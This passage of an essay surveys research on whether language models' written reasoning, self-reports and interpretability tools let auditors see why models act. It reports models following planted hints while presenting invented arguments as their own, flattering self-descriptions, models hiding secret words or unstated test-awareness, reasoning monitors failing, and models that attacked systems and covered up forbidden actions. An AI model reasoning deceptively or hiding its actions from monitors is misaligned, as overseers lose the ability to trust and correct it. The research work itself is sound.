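The distinction is sound but does not help an auditor much. If a loan officer truthfully lists an applicant's income and debts but leaves out that she rejected him for his accent, her explanation is incomplete in the one respect that matters. An auditor who reads one explanation also gets no benefit from the other fifteen. Reasoning can also mislead its reader even when it contributes to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that unmentioned hints influenced answers partly through the reasoning, so a hint may lead a model to write a one-sided argument that then leads it to the hinted answer.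 The argument is a cause of the answer, but a reader cannot tell from it why the model argued for that side.

An auditor also cannot assume that a model with accurate answers explains them faithfully. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) measured faithfulness in another way and found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers.

### Reasoning that a model has to write out

A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it produces. If a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this makes written reasoning more informative on hard tasks, where it has to include the calculations the model can only do in writing, than on tasks where the model can reach an answer first and rationalise it afterwards.

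They tested this on Google's Gemini models, and Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, extended the test to eleven models from six families. A simple hint gave a wrong answer outright, in a label attached to the question. A complex hint gave a sum to work out, such as (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, which makes 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to option C. To allow for chance, they calculated

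Δ = (share of questions on which the model gives the hinted answer without mentioning the hint) − (share on which it gives that answer with no hint)

With simple hints, Δ was positive for every model and ranged from 0.03 to 0.38, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the highest. With complex hints, Δ fell to 0.05 for GPT-5.5 and close to zero for most other models. Claude Opus 4.8 still often followed complex hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation.

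This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning reveals more of how it reached its answer when the task is hard, but the experiment cannot show why. A model may have been unable to work out the hint without writing out the steps, or it may have been less likely to follow a planted answer after writing down where the answer came from.

Which tasks are hard also depends on the model. Dhoot and colleagues measured how much accuracy each model lost when it had to work out a hint without writing anything. Most models lost a lot when the hint required multiplying long numbers, but Opus 4.8 lost at most 12 percentage points. The hint used only the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a model that has learned this shortcut can skip most of the multiplication. An auditor who assumes that a task requires written work could be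 wrong because the model has learned a similar shortcut.

The models also often wrote out calculations that they could have done silently. This helps auditors, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that models could stop doing this if developers train them against a monitor that reads their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports that monitoring sometimes fails even when the model needs to write its reasoning down.

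Training can also affect how openly a model follows a hint. Dhoot and colleagues compared successive versions of OLMo-3, whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on sample answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, stated that it conflicted with the hinted one, and openly chose the hinted one anyway. In one case it wrote, "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, the model followed hints less often, but when it did, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own. Among answers that followed a hint, the share that didn't acknowledge it rose from 43% to 57%. The comparison covers only one family of models, but it suggests how training that rewards better-looking answers could make explanations less faithful.

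### Using explanations to predict behaviour

A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on this. A model might read a patient's description, say whether the patient has heart disease, and explain why. A second model then predicted what the first would say about a similar patient, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

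gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains between 11% and 37%.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men.

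An explanation can be helpful without self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, much as Nisbett and Bellows compared people's reports with outsiders' guesses. The substitute explanations produced gains of 28% to 33%, depending on the model family, and the models' own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The models therefore probably had some information about themselves that outsiders lacked, but another capable model's explanation could provide roughly nine tenths of the benefit.

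Models do even worse when they have to predict their own behaviour in general. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked models how often they would, for example, abandon a correct answer if a user objected, and compared the predictions with measured rates. The correlation was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. Large commercial models showed no more self-knowledge than small ones. Models also described themselves too favourably, estimating rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

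### Asking a model about what it has learned

Researchers can also give a model a new habit and ask about that. This matters for non-propositional expertise, because the model learns the habit from examples and nobody tells it the rule. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between flats. For each character they drew five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute, such as ceiling height or floor area. The character picks the option with the higher score:

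score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

Here the x's are an option's attributes and the w's are their weights. The researchers trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then estimated the weights the models were using from new choices, and in separate conversations asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute.

| Reported weights came from | Correlation with weights in use, GPT-4o | Correlation with weights in use, GPT-4o-mini |
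|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models served as a control, and their results show that common sense was not enough to guess the weights, which were random and as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones. The models also could not have inferred the weights from their earlier choices, because they had made those choices in other conversations. For the third row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on the correct weights of half the characters and tested them on the other half.

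The experiment shows that a system can learn a skill from examples alone and then put part of it into words. But a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, so an auditor who relied on such a report would often be wrong about the weight of a particular attribute. The skill was also unusually easy to state, since five numbers describe it completely, and a model that has learned to diagnose illness may not use anything so simple.

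Plunkett and colleagues built on work by Betley and colleagues, who had trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices earlier in 2025. When asked about themselves, the models described their new tendency with significant accuracy, although the training examples never named it. In a similar later study, *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on data that makes models behave harmfully in general. The resulting models rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and further training that reversed the behaviour also lowered the ratings.

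Such a model need not examine itself to describe itself correctly. Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also make it more likely to call itself a risk-taker. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) makes this more plausible. It found that a very small change to the weights was enough to produce the self-descriptions, and that adding a single pattern to the network's internal activity reproduced the whole effect. If one change causes both the habit and the description, the description may be accurate only for habits acquired this way. That would explain why Blandfort and Pawar found so little self-knowledge about ordinary behaviour.

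### Detecting a planted thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for self-knowledge of a more immediate kind. He recorded a network's internal activity while it read text connected with some concept, such as words in capital letters, and subtracted its activity on ordinary text. Adding the difference to the activity at one layer plants the concept:

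h′ = h + αv

Lindsey planted a concept in a model by adding a difference vector, scaled to a chosen strength, to the model's normal activity. He told the model that he might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when he chose the layer and strength well. When he planted no concept, they normally reported nothing.

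Lindsey sets four conditions for introspection:

- The report is accurate.
- It depends causally on the internal state, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model does not infer the state from text it has already written.
- The model represents the state as its own before reporting it, and does not simply say a word that the state makes likely.

The experiment supports the first three, at least on the successful trials, because the models reported a planted thought before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. Lindsey says he has only indirect evidence for the fourth.

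Another of his experiments shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when he also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier internal activity, it replied that it had meant to say the word, even though he had written it.

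A simpler explanation for successful detection is that planting a concept makes the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this bias in a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, by also asking it questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) argues that the bias cannot fully explain the results in larger open models. If a pattern worked only by pushing the network towards "yes", the opposite pattern should push it towards "no". But in 23.3% of the pairs tested among easily detected concepts, both a pattern and its opposite triggered detection.

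The ability to detect planted concepts seems to come from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma 3 27B reported a planted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. Afterwards it gave no false alarms, but it detected only 10.8% of concepts planted at moderate strength. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind its refusals, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. Correct naming also rose, but only to 24.1% of trials. The researchers traced detecting and naming to largely separate mechanisms, and *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which tested 821 concepts, likewise describes detection as independent of content. Noticing something unusual would not be enough for a model to explain a diagnosis.

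Training can also teach models to describe their own internal activity. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe the kinds of text that activate particular patterns inside Llama-3.1-8B. In tests on that model's raw internal activity, its own descriptions scored 49.7 out of 100, against 21.1 for those of Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company. They take this as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can have information about itself that outsiders lack. But an earlier Llama model scored 49.3, so the advantage may come from having a similar network rather than the same one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports a study by Song and colleagues in which models were no better at predicting how random their own output settings were than at predicting this for other models.

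### Testing an argument by attacking it

Someone who only needs to know whether a conclusion is true can rely on any sound argument for it, even one that doesn't reflect how the model reached the conclusion. But a model's argument may be too long or technical for anyone to check. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate such a claim before a human judge.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the code, and the other says that one function gives the wrong result for a particular input. The first traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, saying that a software library does not behave as the first system assumes. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the program uses a different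 version. The judge can settle the dispute by checking the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

This works only if the critic can find the mistake. In 2020, Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater splits an easy question into many hard ones. Both sides may know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can locate it. The problem arose naturally in earlier experiments with debate.

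Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose changing the critic's task. The prover, Alice, splits her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose a probability she thinks is wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that smaller claim in the same way. If her argument has a flaw that nobody can locate, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she cannot reliably show that any of those probabilities is wrong. The researchers prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without using much more computation than she does.

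The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument. Suppose her conclusion needs 100 independent steps, all of them correct. If Bob gives each step a probability of 99%, the conclusion's probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore applies only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. For example, many overlapping tests of a program could support a stable argument. An early version of the paper defined stability wrongly, which left an error in the main theorem, but three of its authors have since corrected it.

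The guarantee also requires the claim to break down into parts that people can judge. A chess program could support a move by showing its answer to each reply until the win is obvious. But a network's judgement of a photograph may have no such parts if it rests on hundreds of slight differences that no person can see, and debate cannot supply them.

### What an auditor can do with stated reasons

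An auditor has good grounds to investigate when a model's reasoning openly relies on an answer key, but the lack of any mention is much weaker evidence that the model didn't use one, especially on easy questions. She can still test a stated reason. If a model gives a patient's age as the reason for its diagnosis, she can change the age and see whether the diagnosis changes. She can also repeat the question thirty times with one detail altered, which wouldn't work with a doctor because the doctor would remember the case.

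Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, automated this kind of test. In one investigation, Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", though "max" was not the largest number the code could produce. When the model running the investigation renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the error in only one of 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

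Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would change their own behaviour. The models improved, even on kinds of prompt they had not seen in training. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the behaviour equally well, so an auditor might do just as well to use another model. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. On new investigations, these explanations helped weak models predict the behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

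Experiments with prompts can reveal a cause of a model's behaviour only if somebody thinks to change it. The model's stated reasons can suggest what to try, but they may omit a cause that the person or model running the tests does not guess either. Some causes are also hard to change without changing something else. For example, a model may behave well because it has recognised that it is being tested, without writing this down. An auditor who edits the prompt to look less like a test may change other things that affect the model's behaviour, so she would also need evidence from inside the network.

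## What interpretability finds inside networks

Interpretability researchers can read every number a model computes while it answers, change any of them, and run the model again. An auditor who can only edit prompts can't do this, nor can a psychologist studying a chess master. But the researchers still struggle to describe what the numbers do.

### Finding features

At each layer, a language model has a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. One way to describe a network is to study its individual units, called neurons, one at a time. Researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, guess what those inputs have in common, and test the guess on new inputs.

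Early attempts to interpret neurons individually worked badly. The best-known neuron in one early image network responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains the theory researchers adopted in response, that networks represent concepts with combinations of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 might fire together for a cat, 1 and 3 for a chair, and 2 and 3 for bread, so no single neuron stands for a concept. Because there are far more combinations than neurons, tens of thousands of neurons could represent millions of concepts.

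To find the combinations, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates each activation h as a sum of fixed patterns:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The d's are the patterns, or candidate features, each f is the strength of one pattern in this activation, and b is a constant. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the f's at zero, so a few patterns out of many thousands must account for each activation. A person or another language model then labels each pattern after reading the passages where it is strongest.

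A researcher who already knows which concept she wants to find can use a linear probe, which takes less work. She gets a pattern for cats, for example, by the same subtraction Lindsey used for his planted concepts, then measures how strongly it is present in any new activation.

Sparse autoencoders produce more output than anyone can read, because they list features separately for every token. Even a short conversation can yield thousands to millions of entries, many of them about syntax. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of the conversation first. In one conversation, an assistant was asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and wrongly answered 95. The strongest ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number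 puzzles. A judge preferred the averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when the judge had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. Evidently, the features that best identify a text are not always the ones that best describe it, and newer tools have the same problem.

Labels can also mislead. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that seemed to stand for God but also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no evident connection. Teams that mapped the same model reported different features.

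### Tracing a circuit and testing it

A list of features shows what a network represents, but a network can represent something without using it. To find out which features produced a particular answer, researchers build an attribution graph. They replace parts of the network with a version made of features, run the prompt through it, and calculate how much each feature contributed to each later one:

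contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later feature

Researchers then work backwards from the answer, keeping the largest contributions. The result is a circuit, a diagram of the features that lead from the prompt to the answer.

The circuit is still a hypothesis about the original network. Researchers test it by suppressing a feature in that network, or substituting another, and checking whether the answer changes as the circuit predicts. A drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, since damage to almost any part of a network might cause one.

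*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) explains why such tests need controls. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the huge number of comparisons, so it found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have no skill to explain. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating an explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives.

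### A network that adds with waves

One of the most fully explained neural networks is very small. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was given to it as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50. The network first memorised the training pairs and failed on the others, which it got right only after much longer training.

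The researchers found that the trained network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. Its calculation has three steps:

1. It turns each input, a and b, into the values of waves: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k determines how quickly the wave repeats.
2. It multiplies and combines these values to get the waves for the sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
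   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. It gives each possible answer c a score, using a similar identity, and adds up the scores for several values of k:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The correct answer gets the highest score because a cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 50, setting c = 37 makes a + b − c equal 113, so the angle is 2πk, or k full turns, and every wave gives 37 a score of 1. No other answer from 0 to 112 gets that score, because 113 is prime.

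A single wave would not separate the answers well. With k = 14, the wrong answer, 45, scores 0.998, while the correct answer, 37, scores 1. The network the researchers studied most closely used five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 37 scores 5 in total and 45 scores only about 1.4, because 45 scores below zero on two of the waves.

The formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the five waves, the network did no better than chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, it did slightly better than before. This is strong evidence that the network uses the waves to add, and that they are not just a pattern an observer can read into it.

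### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial, general-purpose language model, added 36 and 59. The model used two paths at once. Features on one path represented the rough sizes of the numbers and led to a feature for sums near 92. Features on the other represented the last digits. One of these responded to a number ending in 6 paired with a number ending in 9, and led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

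Both paths are needed to get the answer. Suppose the first narrows the sum to the ten numbers from 88 to 97, and the second gives the last digit as 5. The sum must then be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schools teach addition this way, and the method justifies the answer, but the circuit contained no carrying step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from text in which people describe their own method, while training shaped the circuit to get the answer right.

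The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also appeared in text that contained no written sum. The journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so the year of a volume is 1959 plus its number. When the model had to supply the year of volume 36, the same feature helped produce the final 5 of 1995. This is the kind of shared internal cause that Martin Davies requires for tacit knowledge of a rule. It is better evidence than the Eiffel Tower editing experiments because the model was already using this mechanism.

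The description is much less complete than the one for the small network. An attribution graph leaves out the computation that determines which earlier tokens the model attends to, and its features only approximate the original activations. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether trained skill has a higher-level description

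The Dreyfus brothers held that what an expert or a network learns from experience cannot be described above the level of neurons, even in principle. A small network that learned to add is a counterexample to this as a general claim about trained networks. It learned from examples without being given a theory, and a few lines of trigonometry describe how it adds.

Those lines also answer the brothers' earlier objection that the features a network develops on its own would not capture the structure of its domain. Mathematicians had long known that numbers that start again at zero after 112 form a circle, and the network developed features that are positions on circles.

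Claude's method combines a remembered result for a pair of digits with a rough sense of size, which is closer to the brothers' picture of an expert responding to familiar cases. They also said that experts who are pressed for rules fall back on the ones they learned as beginners, and the model's explanation that it carries the one similarly repeats a textbook rule. The brothers described some of the outward signs well, but they were wrong to infer that a system which does not follow the textbook rule has no other method that anyone can describe.

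A defender could fairly reply that arithmetic already has a theory, while surgery and teaching do not. Researchers could recognise the small network's method because they already knew the trigonometry. A network that diagnoses illness may use hundreds of weak cues that combine differently from case to case, and an accurate description of it might be too long for anyone to use. The two examples remove the general reason for expecting every description to fail, but they do not show how human brains acquire skill.

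Researchers disagree about how much of a large network they can describe. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the theory of combinations was largely a mistake. The neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share. Other neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and gradually took on related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

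In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi considers the new work important but points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Cammarata calls the claim a working hypothesis and says the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activity counts.

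In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether single neurons are useful as well as easy to label. Neurons they selected without further training detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. This supports the view that many neurons have a describable effect.

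Labeling every neuron would not explain a skill, just as defining every word in an argument would not explain the argument. The explanation of the small network was convincing because it covered how the features combine as well as what they are. Nobody has described how features combine for most of what a large model does.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If a machine's skill can be described, people might be able to learn it. Ophthalmologists learned five retinal features that researchers had put into words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach chess players concepts taken directly from a network's activations.

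They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. For each candidate concept they looked for a pattern v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ is the network's activation on a position from the chosen line, and z⁻ is its activation on a position from the rejected line. The pattern therefore measures something present in the play AlphaZero preferred.

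Most such patterns would be useless for teaching, so the researchers kept only those that passed two tests. First, the concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trained on positions that illustrated it would agree more often with the stronger version about other positions of the same kind. Second, the concept had to be new to people, which the researchers judged by checking that activations from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than activations from human games.

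Four leading grandmasters then worked through chess puzzles illustrating several concepts, first without help. Next they studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they attempted new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often in the last phase than in the first, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

Each player saw so few puzzles in each phase that the smallest improvement amounts to about one more correct answer. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions, so some of the improvement could have come from practice, easier puzzles in the last phase, or a general sense of which moves AlphaZero tends to choose. Because AlphaZero's choices defined the right answers, the scores measure how often players agreed with it, and only indirectly how strong they were.

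The grandmasters also learned from examples rather than statements, working out for themselves what the positions had in common. This is some evidence that people can acquire part of a machine's skill without a verbal account of it. But learning to prefer the same moves as the network is of little help to an auditor, who needs to know why the network prefers them.

### Why full explanation was set aside

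For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to do for large models what Nanda and colleagues had done for the small one, by breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

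Lindsey also gives two reasons based on urgency. The first is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without stating its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The second is that models have already misbehaved, including by attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to know what a model was responding to when it acted, and they cannot wait for a complete theory.

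Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and seven colleagues described moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which they could measure progress.

These decisions show that fully explaining a large model takes a lot of time and resources with present methods, not that it is impossible. For now, anyone auditing such a model has to work with partial descriptions.

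### Translating activity into words

According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving easier than fully explaining it, and Anthropic monitors models in use with systems based on such translation tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the method. They make two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation, ĥ, close to the original, h. The researchers report success as the share of variation that the rebuilt activations capture:

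share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so a reconstructor that always output the average would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Initial training on summaries of text brings the copies' score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed the other words to match. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the second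 line with a different rhyme, usually "mouse" or "house".

In another test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The text descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which is a slower method, supported this explanation by showing that a feature for numbers ending in 91, from the model's own calculation, outweighed one for numbers ending in 92, from the tool.

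The tool can also put into words what a model fails to state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested how well the small model Qwen3-8B could judge a writer's native language, a blogger's age group and the period of a piece of old prose. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Its activations evidently contained information that it could not report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so another model can state what Qwen3-8B cannot. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. Translating the difference between such a model's activations and those of the original model into words revealed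 the secret word in most cases.

These successes may not extend to every kind of skill. Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words an internal state tends to make the model produce later. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*, Anthropic's work with it suggests that models have a small workspace of concepts they can put into words, which they use for multi-step reasoning, and that other processing is more automatic. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, have since improved the lens so that it finds the intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably. If the division is real, such tools will reveal more about thoughts the model could have stated anyway than about the automatic processing that presumably underlies a skill like recognising a face.

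### How often the translations are wrong

These tools have no single error rate because the tests measure different things. In one, researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They translated activations at 50 random points in each transcript into descriptions, and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. This happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. For comparison, they ran the same check on transcripts of ordinary coding work. Bazzani and Mossing looked for signs that a model knew it had made something up, and also ran their check on honest transcripts.

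*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a test of a similar tool built by Chalnev, in which a description had to identify the right activation among 1,000. Karvonen and colleagues showed by experiment that certain changes to the prompt altered a model's behaviour, then checked whether the descriptions stated this cause.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The description picks out the right activation from 1,000 (Chalnev's tool) | 95.7% |
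| Editing the description changes the rhyme (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | about 50% |
| Ordinary coding transcripts flagged as showing awareness of a test (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Honest transcripts flagged as showing fabrication (Bazzani and Mossing) | about 1% |
| The description states the cause of the behaviour (Karvonen and colleagues) | 0.6% |

False alarms look rare, and the two flagged coding transcripts were hardly errors, since both were conversations about designing tests. Missed cases are a bigger problem. On a test of whether Opus 4.6 would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing did, partly because they covered only 50 random points in a long response.

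The last row matters most for explanation. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that made the difference and the resulting behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues also gave another model the transcript and asked it to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter the behaviour. Its predictions were no better with the descriptions, a sparse autoencoder, or a third tool that answers questions about activations than with the transcript alone.

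### Whether a translation can be unfaithful

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions make false claims about the text the model is reading, and that these claims remained about as common throughout training. The claims usually get the theme right and the details wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. An auditor can catch such a mistake by reading the passage, but she cannot use the passage to check a claim that the model is trying to deceive someone.

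Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training method leaves room for false descriptions. A good reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify the activation, and a false description can do that. Suppose someone at a party points out "the man by the window drinking wine". The listener will find the right man even if his glass contains grape juice. Šekrst and Geld see a similar problem in a model's written reasoning, and in people who sincerely give reasons that did not produce their judgements.

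Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a single true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But false claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones. A description that names the wrong Korean chronicle, for example, still helps the reconstructor get roughly the right result. Reconstruction is therefore only a weak test of whether any particular claim is true.

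Bazzani and Mossing also found that with longer training, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at revealing the period of a text or how the model had solved a mathematical problem. A description has limited space, and training fills it with whatever helps to rebuild the activation, whether or not that information is useful to an auditor.

One remedy is to penalise false claims, but this can make the descriptions vague. One passage advertised a university event where students could win Cornell gift cards. The ordinary tool wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. A version penalised for false claims throughout training described only a "likely university setting", which is true but much less specific. Bazzani and Mossing had more success applying the penalty briefly at the end of training. This made the checkable claims more accurate but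 the tool less sensitive to concepts they had planted.

A description can be faithful to an activation without explaining what the model did. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and explicitly does not judge whether it describes the computation that follows. A true claim that the model represented a professor's opinion would pass this test even if the opinion had no effect on the answer.

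The activation may not contain the missing information. Bazzani and Mossing tried to tell from descriptions of activations whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer or the model would have made the same mistake without it. None of their improvements to the tool helped much with this. They suggest that a single activation may carry little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, an auditor with a perfect translation would still have to change something and run the model again to find the cause.

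## How medicine, law and mathematics rely on judgements without full explanations

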